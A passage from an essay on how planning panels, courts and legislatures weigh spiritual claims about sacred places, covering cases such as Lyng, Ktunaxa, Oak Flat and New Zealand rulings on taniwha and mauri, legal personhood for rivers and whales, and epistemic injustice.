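Birch would object to letting the engineers decide by arithmetic. Whoever enters 5 units for the patients and 8 for the villagers has already made a moral judgement that the sum does not show. He calls the general problem the "tyranny of expert values" and illustrates it with Britain's school closures in March 2020, when scientific advisers in effect weighed the harm to children against the danger of running out of intensive care beds. The worked example is therefore better for finding out which considerations could change the decision than for making it.

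In place of a single sum, he proposes four tests of whether a precaution is proportionate to a risk. He designed them for sentience candidates, so his framework does not require anyone to apply them on behalf of a spring. The authority could still borrow them, and they work better for the villagers' loss than for the being's:

- **Permissible in principle:** A precaution must not violate basic rights, among which Birch includes freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The authority could not require every driver to make an offering at the spring.
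- **Adequate:** It must reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if that is impossible, as far as any permissible option can. Nobody can say whether a bridge would protect the being, but the villagers can say whether it would leave them a spring they could still use.
- **Reasonably necessary:** It must not impose costs beyond what adequacy requires. If a bridge is enough for the villagers, the authority should not send ambulances on a long detour.
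- **Consistent:** Differences in treatment need a justification other than prejudice. An authority that takes its roads round churchyards would have to explain why it would not do so for a spring.

People will disagree about what is acceptable or necessary, so Birch would give these judgements to a panel of randomly chosen citizens. Experts would explain the risks and options, and the citizens would discuss them in groups of 10 to 25 before voting together. He wants at least 150 members so that the panel resembles the population, but that may not be enough to include the people most affected. In a county of 60,000 people, 300 of them villagers, a random panel of 150 would have about a 47% chance of containing no villagers. To address this, he would let the panel add members from an affected minority, although it could choose not to.

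The panel would also need to understand how unlikely the harm to the being is. Birch recommends that experts use agreed verbal labels for ranges of probability, as the British government does, but he criticises the government's scale for calling anything up to 5% a "remote chance". The engineers' example shows why that range is too wide. At 5%, the expected harm to the being would be 50 units, enough to justify the detour by itself, while at 0.1% it is only 1 unit.

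Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that panels of this size could deliberate properly without taking a very long time, and they ask who would choose the options. Panels on consciousness would also have to master technical disputes, but that problem is smaller here because citizens don't need a theory of consciousness to understand what the villagers or the patients would lose. Their prediction that panels will protect established customs and interests is more serious, because most members would probably know what it is like to lose a churchyard or wait for an ambulance, while few would ever have greeted a spring.

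The philosopher Cristina Lafont further objects that even if a panel has good reasons for its decision, everyone outside it must defer to reasons they have not heard or accepted. Birch replies that panels should only make recommendations and that elected representatives should decide whether to follow them. Families who faced the longer drive could then vote against the politicians who had chosen it. The villagers could do the same if the road went over the spring, but as 300 people in a county of 60,000, they would be unlikely to change the result.

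## How courts and legislatures have handled spiritual claims

If the county's representatives choose the shorter road, the villagers can still sue. A judge would have to decide the case without knowing whether anyone lives in the spring. Some courts have protected believers' freedom to worship, and others have required officials to weigh a belief against the other interests at stake. Courts and parliaments have also made sacred things legal persons, which can hold rights or duties under the law, as companies can.

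### Freedom to worship

The American case most like the villagers' also concerned a public road. In 1982 the U.S. Forest Service completed its environmental study for a paved road through the Chimney Rock area of a national forest in California. Yurok, Karuk and Tolowa people held rituals there that depended on privacy, silence and undisturbed surroundings. The Yurok believed that the Woge, spirits who lived in Yurok country before there were people, had moved up into these mountains. They believed that someone in the right physical and mental state could go there and ask the Woge for luck and power.

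The government won *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988) in the U.S. Supreme Court by five votes to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that the road would not coerce anyone into violating their beliefs. The encyclopedia entry *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery* explains that the government therefore didn't have to show a compelling reason for building it. O'Connor was willing to assume that the road would virtually destroy the tribes' ability to practise their religion, but she wrote that no government could operate if it had to satisfy every citizen's religious needs, and that the forest was "after all, its land". She declined to judge whether the tribes' beliefs were true.

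O'Connor's test works better for religions that aren't tied to particular places. A man loses his place of worship whether the police keep him out of his church or a motorway is built over it, but only the first is coercion in her sense. Justice William Brennan made this point in dissent, and *Free Exercise Claims Over Indigenous Sacred Sites* quotes his remark that Native American faith is "inextricably bound to the use of land". He would have protected places that believers could show were central to their religion. O'Connor replied that judges would then have to tell some believers that they had misunderstood what mattered in their own faith. Both objections are good, and choosing between them depends partly on whether one worries more about judges ranking beliefs or governments building over sacred sites.

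The tribes lost the case, but Congress later protected the land along the route, and the Forest Service never finished the road.

Canadian judges heard a claim more directly about a spirit. The Ktunaxa of British Columbia regard the Jumbo Valley, which they call Qat'muk, as the home of Grizzly Bear Spirit, and a company wanted to build a year-round ski resort there. *Ktunaxa Nation v British Columbia*, an account by the law firm Bennett Jones, describes nearly two decades of negotiations before the province approved a development agreement in 2012. Late in the process, the Ktunaxa concluded that no compromise was possible because the resort would drive the Spirit out of the valley and destroy the foundation of their beliefs.

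In *Ktunaxa Nation v. British Columbia (Forests, Lands and Natural Resource Operations)* (2017), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the Ktunaxa's appeal against a ski resort on land they hold sacred. Seven of them held that the constitution protects people's freedom to hold beliefs and act on them, but not the "object of beliefs", as quoted in Raymer's *Building ski resort on sacred land not a breach of freedom* (2017). The Ktunaxa could still believe in the Spirit and worship it. Law Times' *Minister's decision to approve ski resort not engaging First Nation's freedom* reports that the majority also feared that protecting the Spirit's presence would put deeply held personal beliefs under judicial scrutiny. Mondaq's *SCC clarifies application of Charter protection of freedom of religion* reports that a lower court had given a different reason, that believers can't use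 religious freedom to restrict the behaviour of people who don't share their belief.

The other two judges thought that the minister's approval did infringe the Ktunaxa's freedom, because worship would lose its point for people who believed that the Spirit had gone. This seems right, and a judge would only have to ask whether the Ktunaxa sincerely believed that the resort would drive Grizzly Bear Spirit away, not whether it exists. But these two judges also let the approval stand. They considered it proportionate, since stopping the resort would have given one group control over more than fifty square kilometres of public land.

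Laidlaw (2017), in *Silencing the Qat’muk Grizzly Bear Spirit*, counted thirteen outside parties allowed to take part in the case and asked who spoke for the Spirit. Under the court's approach, nobody needed to, because the government owed the disputed duty to the Ktunaxa. In 2020 the developer gave up its rights in the valley in a deal funded by the federal government and private foundations, and the Ktunaxa began planning a protected area.

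Oak Flat in Arizona, which the Apache call Chi'chil Bildagoteel, has fared worse. The Apache have held ceremonies, prayed and gathered medicinal plants there for centuries. In December 2014 Congress authorised the Forest Service to exchange it for land owned by Resolution Copper, a mining company. Unlike the claimants in 1988, the Apache could invoke the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993. As Angelus News' *Mining that will destroy site sacred to Native Americans to proceed* explains, the act forbids the federal government to "substantially burden" anyone's religion unless it has a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means of pursuing it.

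In March 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, nevertheless ruled against the campaign group Apache Stronghold by six votes to five. The majority read "substantially burden" in light of the 1988 decision and held that a government does not impose such a burden merely by disposing of its own land. The judges therefore didn't have to decide whether the copper was important enough, or whether the company could extract it less destructively. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2025, Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that his colleagues would surely have heard a case about a plan to demolish a historic cathedral. He may be right, but the government doesn't usually own cathedrals, and the Ninth Circuit majority's argument depends on who owns the land.

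On 13 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected further challenges from the San Carlos Apache Tribe, environmental groups and others, and the government handed over title to the land the same day. The judges acknowledged "grave harms to Native religious practice" but said Congress had made its choice, according to WTOP News' *Apache women seek court intervention as federal land is turned over* (2026). On 29 September the court refused to reconsider the ruling before a larger panel, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider Oak Flat Land Transfer* (2026). *9th Circuit rejects Oak Flat rehearing* (Krol, 2026) reports that a dissent said "We were wrong" and that another Apache Stronghold lawsuit is still pending. The campground remains open for now. The mine is expected to open in the mid-2030s, according to The Dialog's *Trump administration clears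 path for Arizona Copper Mine amid religious freedom dispute*.

In all these cases, the judges accepted that believers might lose a great deal but found no right that the government had to respect. British judges, by contrast, treated Shambo's slaughter as an interference that the state had to justify, but he lived on the temple's own land. The villagers' chances would therefore depend heavily on who owned the hillside.

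### Belief as something to weigh

New Zealand's planning and environmental laws require officials to consider Māori beliefs and the relationship of Māori with their ancestral lands, waters, sacred sites and other *taonga* (treasured things), whoever owns the land. Officials must then weigh practical benefits against spiritual harms that they can't measure or confirm.

In July 2000 the Environmental Risk Management Authority, a government regulator, approved a field test of cattle with an inserted human gene sequence. Scientists at the institute AgResearch hoped the cows' milk would contain a human protein useful for multiple sclerosis research. The institute stood on the ancestral land of Ngāti Wairere, a Māori kin group. They objected that mixing species interfered with the *whakapapa*, or genealogy, and the *mauri*, or life force, of both cattle and humans. They said this would offend their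 values, desecrate the land and make people ill, and that some might die. Only moving the experiment somewhere else would have satisfied them.

The High Court heard the appeal, *Bleakley v Environmental Risk Management Authority*, in 2001. It could correct only errors of law, so it did not consider whether genetic engineering was right or wrong. According to the Māori Law Review's *April 2001 Contents* (2001), Ngāti Wairere won an important point when Justice McGechan rejected AgResearch's argument that beliefs such as those about whakapapa were not taonga in their own right. He observed that Western culture also prizes intangible things such as freedom and honesty. He thought it very unlikely that Parliament had wanted officials to consider how Māori felt about a particular hill but ignore whakapapa.

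The statute only required the Authority to "take into account" these relationships. McGechan interpreted this to mean that the Authority had to consider them alongside everything else, but could give them "considerable, moderate, little, or no weight at all".

The judges treated the claims about illness and spiritual harm separately. Ngāti Wairere had predicted physical effects, so the Authority could ask for evidence of them and ask how widely people in the tribe held the belief. McGechan accepted that such questions might cause offence but called them an "entirely valid scientific inquiry". No evidence could establish the spiritual harm. The Authority accepted that its decision would affect something Ngāti Wairere treasured, but concluded that the knowledge from the research was worth more.

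Justice Goddard agreed with the result but saw a difficulty with this balance. The Authority had no evidence of the illnesses, but it also had no clear view of the research's practical benefits. It had chosen one uncertain good over another, partly because information seemed easier to recognise than life force. She did not think this was unlawful. But she rejected the Authority's suggestion that officials need never decide according to Māori spiritual beliefs, and said that in some cases the law might require it. McGechan also thought that officials could decide the other way on a different application, one that promised New Zealand less benefit and faced better evidence of harm to people's health. It might come from a foreign company that would not share its findings, or from a company that could not contain its animals as well.

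The court sent the decision back to the Authority because the officials had not stated which criteria from their methodology they had relied on. The judges added that the Authority could reach the same decision again. They also said it should not have worried about having to refuse every similar application in future, since that was a problem for Parliament. They avoided saying whether cattle or people have a life force that an inserted gene could disturb.

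A year later, judges heard a case involving Takauere, a *taniwha*, or powerful water being. The government wanted to build a 350-bed prison on a former dairy farm at Ngāwhā, in the north of the country. The works would divert a stream where Takauere lives. Jackson reported that Takauere protects the waterways from which people take food. An objector compared the works to "throwing mud in his eye". The government's side replied that the stream would end up close to its old course, with cleaner water. The regional council refused permission on Māori cultural and spiritual grounds, and the corrections minister appealed.

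The NZ Herald reported that one of the minister's experts described the taniwha at the hearing as something in people's minds. Another argument from the minister's side was closer to the engineers'. Wira Gardiner, a consultant on cultural issues, testified that farm pollution and old mine workings threatened the life force of the land and water more than a prison would. He argued from the objectors' own beliefs and disputed only the conclusion they drew, which made his argument easier for someone who believed in Takauere to consider.

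In *Beadle v Minister of Corrections* (2002), the Environment Court overruled the council. It held that the Resource Management Act, New Zealand's main planning law, gave it no basis for protecting the domain of a taniwha or any other metaphysical being. The Act did require the court to consider Māori people's relationship with the place, and the court found that the prison could go ahead. Cultural Survival's *Court rules in favor of prison despite Maori protests* reports that the High Court upheld the decision.

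The court didn't have to decide whether Takauere existed, but leaving him out of what it weighed had the same effect on the outcome as deciding that there was no chance of harming him. This will matter little to anyone who thinks the chance was very low. It was a serious loss for the objectors, because the court considered their relationship with the water but set aside the being they believed that relationship was with.

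The same court gave more weight to a spiritual harm in 2004. A district council wanted to install tidal gates and turn an inlet of Manukau Harbour into a lake for water sports. According to the Pluralism Project's *Environment Court Rejects Plan for Tidal Gates* (2004), Judge Gordon Whiting rejected the plan partly because the water's *wairua*, or spirit, would decay behind the gates and then affect the wider harbour when they opened. He predicted this as plainly as he might have predicted a build-up of silt. The loss of bird habitat also counted against the plan, as did its purely recreational benefit, so the case doesn't show that harm to a spirit would have been enough by itself.

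Another decision that year concerned a power company's diversion of water from several rivers, including the Whanganui. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor reports that the Environment Court found the worst effect on Māori was spiritual. The court let the diversions continue but cut the company's permit from 35 years to 10, to give the two sides time to reach what it called a "meeting of the minds". A summary of the *Ngati Rangi 2006 decision* (2006) explains that the High Court held this was an error of law, because the Environment Court should have asked what best promoted sustainable management. The shorter permit was a sensible idea, since talking might ease the dispute in a way that measurement could not, but Parliament had not given the court the task of helping the two sides agree.

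These decisions interpret particular statutes, and the statutes have been changing. A new Environmental Protection Authority took over the regulator's work in 2011. In the same year the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown, found that the law on genetically modified organisms did not protect Māori interests well enough. The government introduced a separate gene technology bill in December 2024 and two bills to replace the Resource Management Act a year later. Tukaki (2026) reports in *Mad End-of-Term Tiriti Dash* that by September 2026 the government was also hurrying legislation through Parliament before an election, including three bills aimed at references to the treaty. Anyone relying on *Bleakley* or *Beadle* should first check whether the wording the judges interpreted is still in force.

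### A deity that can sue

Indian courts have long allowed Hindu temple deities to own property and bring lawsuits. In 1925 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for British India, heard a dispute in the Mullick family over whether one member could move the family's idol to his own house during his turn to lead its worship. The judges called the idol a "juristic entity" and held that people had to respect its will about its location. They sent the case back so that a disinterested person could represent the idol.

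Indian law treats a deity as the owner of property dedicated to its worship so that the property keeps serving the purpose its donors intended. People give land and money for this worship and expect it to continue after they die. If their heirs or the priests owned the property, they could sell it. Judges and accountants can apply this rule without believing that the idol has opinions or is anything more than stone.

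The Supreme Court of India relied on this reasoning in its Ayodhya judgment of November 2019. Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born at a site in Ayodhya where a mosque stood from the sixteenth century until a mob demolished it in 1992. One of the lawsuits over the site, filed in 1989, had as its plaintiffs Ram, as the resident deity, and the birthplace itself. Their lawyers argued that the ground was also a legal person because worshippers revered it as divine.

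The five judges accepted the deity as a legal person, but not the land. They were chiefly concerned about how recognizing the land as a person would affect other people's claims to it. When a deity owns land, a rival can still dispute the title, for instance by showing a better deed or long possession. If the land is itself a person, nobody can own it, so the rival's claim fails before anyone looks at the evidence. The Muslim parties would have lost any rights in the site because of a belief they did not share. The judges said that courts in a country with many religions could not decide who owns land by asking whose faith was stronger.

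The judges did not dispute that Hindus sincerely held the belief, and did not decide whether Ram was born there. They awarded the site for a temple based on evidence of who had used which parts of it, and ordered the government to give the Muslim side five acres elsewhere. They also called the destruction of the mosque a serious violation of the law. Critics doubt that the evidence of possession was as one-sided as the judges thought. Someone who rejects the award can still accept the argument about legal personality, which was meant to protect the side that lost.

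The argument applies to the spring. If a court declared the spring a person because the villagers revere it, the court would also settle the claims of the patients and of any farmer with a right to draw water, none of whom share the belief. A shrine beside the spring could own a strip of land without settling those claims. The authority could then negotiate with the shrine's trustees or buy the strip without their consent, as it could with any other landowner.

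In March 2017 judges in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared that the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries were legal persons. They cited the rivers' importance to Hindus and precedents that treated Hindu idols as legal persons, and they appointed three officials to act as the rivers' parents. The state government appealed, asking whether flood victims could now sue the river and who would have to pay them. The officials also had no authority over the governments of the other states the rivers flow through. The Supreme Court stayed the order in July. The precedents were a poor fit for rivers because donors had dedicated property to the idols for a definite purpose, which courts could refer to when people disagreed about its use. Nobody has dedicated the Ganges to a purpose, and hundreds of millions of people use it in conflicting ways.

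### Statutes for particular places

New Zealand's Parliament can work out such details in advance, and has passed three statutes that each make a place a legal person. A 2026 bill to protect whales uses similar language but differs from the statutes in almost every other way.

| Text | What it asserts about the being | Who acts for it | Historical claim it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Urewera Act 2014 (a forest region) | It has its own mana (authority) and life force, and "an identity in and of itself" | A board with a majority of members from the Tūhoe people | The Crown's seizure of Tūhoe land |
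| Te Awa Tupua Act 2017 (the Whanganui River) | It is "an indivisible and living whole", with physical and metaphysical elements | Two people, one nominated by the river's tribes and one by the Crown | The Crown's taking of control over the river |
| Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act 2025 (a mountain and its neighbouring peaks) | The peaks are ancestors and together form a living whole | A body with equal numbers from the tribes and the Crown | The Crown's confiscation of the mountain in 1865 |
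| Tohorā Oranga Bill 2026 (whales) | Whales have mana and a spirit | Nobody in particular | None |

Almost nothing in the three statutes depends on whether their metaphysical statements about living beings are true, and the statements don't show that members of Parliament investigated the question. The two people who act for the Whanganui have the same powers whether or not the river has a spirit, and a member who thought the river was only water could vote for the Act to right a wrong. As the discussion of moral standing showed, a thing can hold legal rights without having any interests for moral rights to protect.

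The statutes mainly deal with past wrongs. Whanganui tribes began petitioning Parliament about their river in the 1870s and were in the courts from 1938. They had always said that the river was one being and an ancestor, while English law divided it into bed, banks and water and treated the ownership of each separately. The tribes and the Crown reached a settlement partly by setting aside the question of who owned the river. The river now owns the parts of its bed that the Crown used to own, nobody gained any rights in the water, and existing private property rights continued. The Crown apologised and paid compensation.

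For this reason some scholars read the Whanganui model as a recognition of Indigenous law more than as an example of rights for nature. The political theorist Mihnea Tănăsescu has warned against conflating the two. The text of the 2017 Act supports this reading. It sets out four values from the tribes' own law, including the saying "I am the River and the River is me", and does not list rights to flow or to be clean. Parliament also did nothing for rivers whose people had no claim to settle. If legislators had been persuaded that rivers in general deserve rights, they would probably have included some of these.

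Aperahama Edwards, who chairs the trust board of the Ngātiwai people, makes a related point about whales in Te Ao Māori News' *Ngātiwai push for whale personhood, aligning laws with whakapapa* (2026). He explains in Māori that whales stand above ordinary people in Māori eyes, but settler law gives its highest standing to persons, so he wants whales to have that standing too. Edwards sees personhood as an imperfect translation of whales' status into a foreign legal language.

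These settlements may also recognise too little Indigenous law. Simon (2026) argues in *The limits of legal personhood* that the Whanganui arrangement will remain a "bicultural compromise" unless it becomes a way for Māori to exercise real authority over their ancestral lands and waters. His complaint has some force, because the Crown drafted the Act, nominates one of the two people who act for the river, and kept control of the water.

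The whale bill is not based on a historical claim. No clause in the draft *Tohorā Oranga Bill* (2026) recognises whales as legal persons, although its sponsor, the Green member of Parliament Teanau Tuiono, describes it as doing so in *Green Member’s Bill to recognise the personhood of tohorā* (Tuiono, 2026). The draft lists five principles, including rights to migrate freely and to live in a healthy environment. Officials acting under any of twelve existing laws would have to "recognise and provide for" these principles and state in writing how they had done so. This duty is stronger than the duty to "take into account" in the *Bleakley* case. But officials would keep their discretion and would have to act consistently with the purpose of each existing law, so a fisheries official could record the whales' right to migrate and still allow boats along the route.

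Whales are also the only beings in the table with good scientific evidence of sentience, so a supporter who rejects the bill's spiritual claims could still back its protections for the whales' own sake, which nobody could do for a mountain on the same grounds. The bill's explanatory note says only that many Pacific peoples see whales as sentient beings and ancestors. In February 2026 the bill entered the ballot from which Parliament draws members' bills at random. Shane Jones, the fisheries minister, opposed it and said people should let whales be whales.

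A Peruvian ruling comes closer to giving rights to nature as such than any of the New Zealand statutes. The Kukama people of the Amazon believe that spirits and drowned relatives live beneath the Marañón River. A federation of Kukama women sued the state and its oil company after repeated spills from a pipeline. In March 2024, a judge in Nauta held that the river had rights, including rights to flow, to be free of pollution and to be restored, and named state bodies and Indigenous organisations as its guardians. A higher court upheld the ruling later that year. The judge did not need to decide whether spirits or drowned relatives live beneath the river, because oil pollution in a source of drinking water is sufficient reason to order repairs.

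The Marañón ruling avoided the worst difficulties of the Ganges order. It ordered specific defendants to address a specific source of pollution, and it gave the plaintiffs a role in caring for the river. It is still vulnerable because a single court order needs the cooperation of officials who fought against it, whereas a statute negotiated over years commits the government that signed it.

### What has changed on the ground

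There is little good evidence about whether any of this protects sacred places, and most of it comes from single cases. The claimants at Chimney Rock and in the Jumbo Valley lost in court, but politics or money later saved both places. Perhaps the lawsuits helped by delaying construction until somebody changed their mind, though Oak Flat shows that years of delay may not be enough. In Manukau Harbour, the judge's decision itself kept the tidal gates out.

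Making a place a legal person hasn't ended arguments about who speaks for it. Te Urewera, a forest, was already a legal person when Tūhoe's governing body began removing old hikers' huts from it in 2022. A Tūhoe man challenged the removals in court, and the High Court found them unlawful.

Some opponents think the statutes do have effects. Jones told Te Ao Māori News that he no longer liked the idea of personhood because the mountain's new status interfered with the desire to mine in Taranaki. He supports mining and was explaining why he opposed another bill, so his remark is weak evidence that the law stopped a mine, but it suggests that at least one minister regards the law as more than a gesture. The Supreme Court stayed the Ganges order in less than four months, so the order had little time to have any effect. The power company still diverts water from the Whanganui's headwaters, as it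 did when the Environment Court found that the diversions were harming the river's spirit.

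## Harms from dismissing such claims and from extending them too far

Officials have harmed people by refusing to listen to them, and believers have done harm by forcing their reverence on people who don't share it. A judge who rules against believers doesn't necessarily wrong them, since she may listen carefully and still think that a prison or a medical experiment matters more.

### Being heard and being believed

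In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term "epistemic injustice" for treating people unfairly as knowers. She described two forms. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice about a speaker's identity, such as her sex or accent, leads listeners to believe her less than they should. Hermeneutical injustice happens when a group has had too little part in shaping society's shared concepts, so others, and sometimes its own members, can't properly understand the group's experiences. Before "sexual harassment" was a familiar idea, a woman whose manager groped her had no recognised way to describe the wrong and no legal claim.

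In *Indigenous Peoples and Epistemic Injustice*, Rebecca Tsosie (2012) applies both ideas to Native peoples in the United States. A tribe that wants the government to protect a sacred place as historic property will probably need an academic to testify for it, even though a traditional healer without a degree may know far more about the place. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court considered a tribal witness's evidence that his people owned a forest in Alaska. The Court decided that the evidence showed only a "hunting and fishing stage of civilization", which gave them no property that the government had to pay for.

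Tsosie's examples of hermeneutical injustice include the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which devastated the fish and wildlife that several Alaska Native communities lived on. The communities sued for the loss of their way of life. The courts treated damage to natural resources as a legal harm but not damage to culture, reasoning that a culture exists in people's minds and hearts, where an oil spill can't damage it. But these communities' culture also depended on the fish and wildlife, and it is hard to pass on a way of life based on fishing without fish.

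These cases differ somewhat from Fricker's example. The harassed women may have lacked a way to understand their own experience, whereas the Alaskans understood theirs but the courts had no legal category for it. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus calls it "willful hermeneutical ignorance" when powerful people refuse to learn concepts that others have worked out.

A court can also understand a claim and still reject it. In 1995 the Native Hawaiian group Hui Mālama tried to stop the U.S. Navy from releasing photographs and research records of ancestral bones. Its members said the bones kept an essence as living beings and that publicity would harm the bones and their descendants. The court accepted that the bones were "living" in Hawaiian belief, but held that the privacy exemption in freedom of information law did not cover unidentified skeletons. Tsosie considers this both testimonial and hermeneutical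 injustice.

The first charge seems too strong, because the judge didn't treat the Hawaiians as unreliable witnesses. He declined to read their view of the dead into a law that also binds people who don't hold it. The second charge is better, since he could have asked whether the photographs invaded the descendants' own privacy. In 2004 the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about photographs of a dead government lawyer, and it didn't depend on treating him as alive. That argument might not have saved the Hawaiians' case, because no family could identify its own relatives among the bones, but it would have addressed their complaint more directly.

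Officials have often disregarded such claims. Tsosie recounts that in 1868 the Surgeon General ordered American soldiers to collect the skulls and other body parts of dead Indians for the Army Medical Museum. By 2008 federal agencies and museums held 118,833 sets of Native American remains that they classed as "culturally unidentifiable". Federal rules that took effect in January 2024 dropped that category and required museums to defer to the traditional knowledge of descendants and tribes. People who see no spiritual significance in bones can still understand why others want to bury their dead.

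The engineers can doubt that a being lives at the spring without doing the villagers an injustice. But it would be unjust to ignore the villagers' records of when the water failed while accepting the same figures from a retired surveyor.

### Birds that carry fire

Some people defend a community's spiritual claims by pointing to its record. They argue that if its members were right about something scientists doubted, outsiders should also trust them about things scientists can't check.

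Many Aboriginal people in northern Australia say that black kites, whistling kites and brown falcons pick up burning sticks and drop them on unburnt grass to drive out prey. Bonta, Gosford and colleagues spent six years collecting reports of this from earlier publications and interviews for *Intentional Fire-Spreading by "Firehawk" Raptors in Northern Australia* (2017). They found knowledge of the behaviour in 12 Aboriginal groups and also drew on seven non-Aboriginal informants. Two of the researchers had seen it themselves. Dick Eussen, who worked as a firefighter at a uranium mine, once put out seven fires that kites had started on the far side of a highway. About 25 birds were hunting there, but only two were good at carrying sticks.

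Disbelief caused practical problems. Fire managers told the researchers that outsiders thought them inexperienced, or suspected them of blaming birds for their own shoddy work. Rangers wanted scientists to accept that the behaviour occurs, which would help them justify including it in their plans. Workers on one cattle station had dealt with the problem by shooting the birds.

The evidence that raptors spread fires by carrying sticks has gaps. The researchers found informants partly through blog posts about the behaviour, and people who had watched fires for decades without seeing a bird carry a stick had little reason to reply. Nobody sent a usable photograph or video, and the researchers knew of no published experiment. They left out unpublished first-hand reports from Aboriginal people because the knowledge is closely tied to protected ceremonies and the researchers were still working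 out how to publish it properly. Most of the non-Aboriginal observers had heard about the behaviour beforehand, which could have affected what they saw, although they had been sceptical. According to The Nature Conservancy's *Australian "Firehawk" Raptors Intentionally Spread Wildfires* (2018), most of those interviewed had seen it no more than a handful of times.

Even so, the many separate reports make it likely that some birds carry burning sticks, though it is less certain that they mean to start fires. Two researchers who had seen birds pick up smouldering sticks in the 1980s thought the birds had grabbed them by accident while diving at prey, and had usually dropped them quickly. Repeated trips to unburnt ground are hard to explain that way. In *Evidence that raptors spread brushfires to flush out prey* (Why Evolution Is True, 2018), a biologist who wanted the story to be true still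 found it puzzling how a bird could learn so many steps.

Bonta and colleagues distinguish these observations from the Dreaming, the Aboriginal traditions about ancestral beings who created the land and its inhabitants. The distinction matters because a good record makes people more credible mainly where the same skills and checks apply. A ranger who is wrong about kites may lose control of a fire and discover his mistake, but nothing similar corrects a mistaken idea about an ancestral being. A kite also has a brain, and a film of its behaviour could show that the Aboriginal observers had misjudged what it intended. These differences remain even if, as a defender could argue, the observers were judging minds in both cases.

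The villagers' record of forecasting the spring's flow therefore gives the engineers reason to trust the next forecast, but very little reason to believe in the being. It also gives the engineers reason to drop any assumption that people who bring offerings to a spring can't observe it carefully.

### Life force in the chemistry syllabus

New Zealanders have argued publicly since 2021 about whether schools should teach *mātauranga Māori*, or Māori knowledge, as part of science. That July, seven professors at the University of Auckland wrote in the *New Zealand Listener* that Indigenous knowledge was valuable for culture and policy but was not science. In a signed reply, more than 2,000 people said that mātauranga complemented other kinds of knowledge and was not inferior to them. The country's Royal Society investigated complaints against some of the professors who were its fellows. It dropped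 the matter in 2022, and two of them resigned their fellowships.

The professors were responding to proposed changes to the national school qualification, the NCEA, under a policy called *mana ōrite*, or equal status. The opposition politician Paul Goldsmith objected to a distinction between Māori understanding and "western science". In a statement published by Scoop, he said that science was universal and that calling it western insulted half the world.

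The fiercest dispute was about *mauri*, the life force that Ngāti Wairere had said an inserted gene would disturb. Panda's Thumb's *Vitalism in New Zealand science education (in Science Magazine)* (2024) reprints a letter by Nicholas Matzke, a critic of the policy, with his comments. The chemistry syllabus required pupils to "recognise that mauri is present in all matter", and its glossary defined mauri as the life force of everything. Dozens of science teachers objected, but the Ministry of Education overrode them, citing mana ōrite. It removed the requirement after 18 months. Matzke found a 2024 course outline that still included revisiting mauri, with the suggestion that this could "sit beside learnings in atomic theory".

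The chemist Paul Kilmartin put the scientific objection well in a talk quoted in *Chemistry Professor Paul Kilmartin on "mauri" in the NZ Chemistry/Biology curriculum* (Panda's Thumb, 2022). He asked who had discovered mauri, a force said to bind the physical to the spiritual, and on what evidence. If it was real, he said, it belonged in every country's chemistry syllabus. He also noted that people sometimes use "mauri" to mean a place's capacity to support life. Ecologists can measure much of that capacity, but their measurements don't show that a spiritual force holds atoms together.

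Defenders of mātauranga are usually defending much more than mauri. The scholar Rangi Matamua told the NZ Herald that Māori used mātauranga to develop complex calendars based on the moon and stars, and that he loved both it and Western science. A teacher in the New Zealand Ministry of Education's *What is Chemistry and Biology about?* was excited that children across the country would learn it alongside biology. According to Matzke, the scientists Amanda Black and Jason Tylianakis argued in *Science* for teaching Indigenous knowledge alongside science rather than as science, and later said that the ministry had removed mauri because its supporting references were inadequate. Others gave a different reason, that putting such concepts into a science syllabus risked recolonising them.

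That last worry should concern people whether or not they believe in mauri. A pupil who has to treat mauri as a kind of chemical bond learns a false account of chemistry and probably a poor account of mauri. Some respondents in *Citizen Space Feedback for SEG*, the public comments on the draft, saw similar problems. One called mātauranga and science "two very distinct systems of knowledge", and another said schools couldn't teach the Māori material without substantial help from Māori.

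The ministry also failed to listen to the teachers. They had raised a specific objection about chemistry, and the ministry did not answer it by citing a policy of equal status. But mauri did not cause every fault in the new courses. The New Zealand Initiative's *Abolishing NCEA science* complained that the four general science standards contained no specific scientific content, such as gravity or genetics, and removing mauri from chemistry would not have changed that.

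A later government moved the other way, releasing a final science curriculum for younger pupils in August 2026. New Zealand Government's *Updated science and social sciences curriculum prepares students for a changing world* (2026) says schools will start using it in 2027. A month after the release, the Waitangi Tribunal found that the wider curriculum changes breached treaty principles, partly because they gave less emphasis to mātauranga. Te Ao Māori News' *Crown breached Treaty principles in national curriculum changes, Tribunal finds* (2026) reports the education minister's reply that the Tribunal had examined an early draft and that officials had consulted nearly 100 Māori academics. Moss (2026), in *What happened to the uniquely Indigenous Māori curriculum?*, quotes the Tribunal's view that the government's approach was "more like an experiment grounded in ideology" than one based on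 evidence. Critics had made a similar complaint about mauri. A school can avoid both complaints about any particular lesson by teaching Māori beliefs as beliefs, and teaching Māori observations of stars or plants as science when the evidence supports them.

### Killing for cows

Many Hindus revere cows without harming anyone, but in India some people have used cow protection to justify beating and killing others. Human Rights Watch's *India vigilante cow protection groups attack minorities* (2019) counted at least 44 people, 36 of them Muslims, killed in such attacks between May 2015 and December 2018. JURIST's *Rights group calls for greater protection against India cow protection vigilante groups* (2019) adds that attackers injured 280 people, and that in a third of the cases, victims' relatives faced charges under laws against cow slaughter.

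No comparable later count exists. BNN Bloomberg (2019) noted that official crime statistics did not record these deaths separately. A new criminal code took effect in July 2024 with a provision on murder by groups motivated by prejudice, such as prejudice over religion or caste. Sehgal, writing in a newspaper linked to the opposition Congress party, objects in *The extortion rackets of cow vigilantes* that the provision leaves out the word "lynching", which makes it easier for police to file ordinary murder charges instead.

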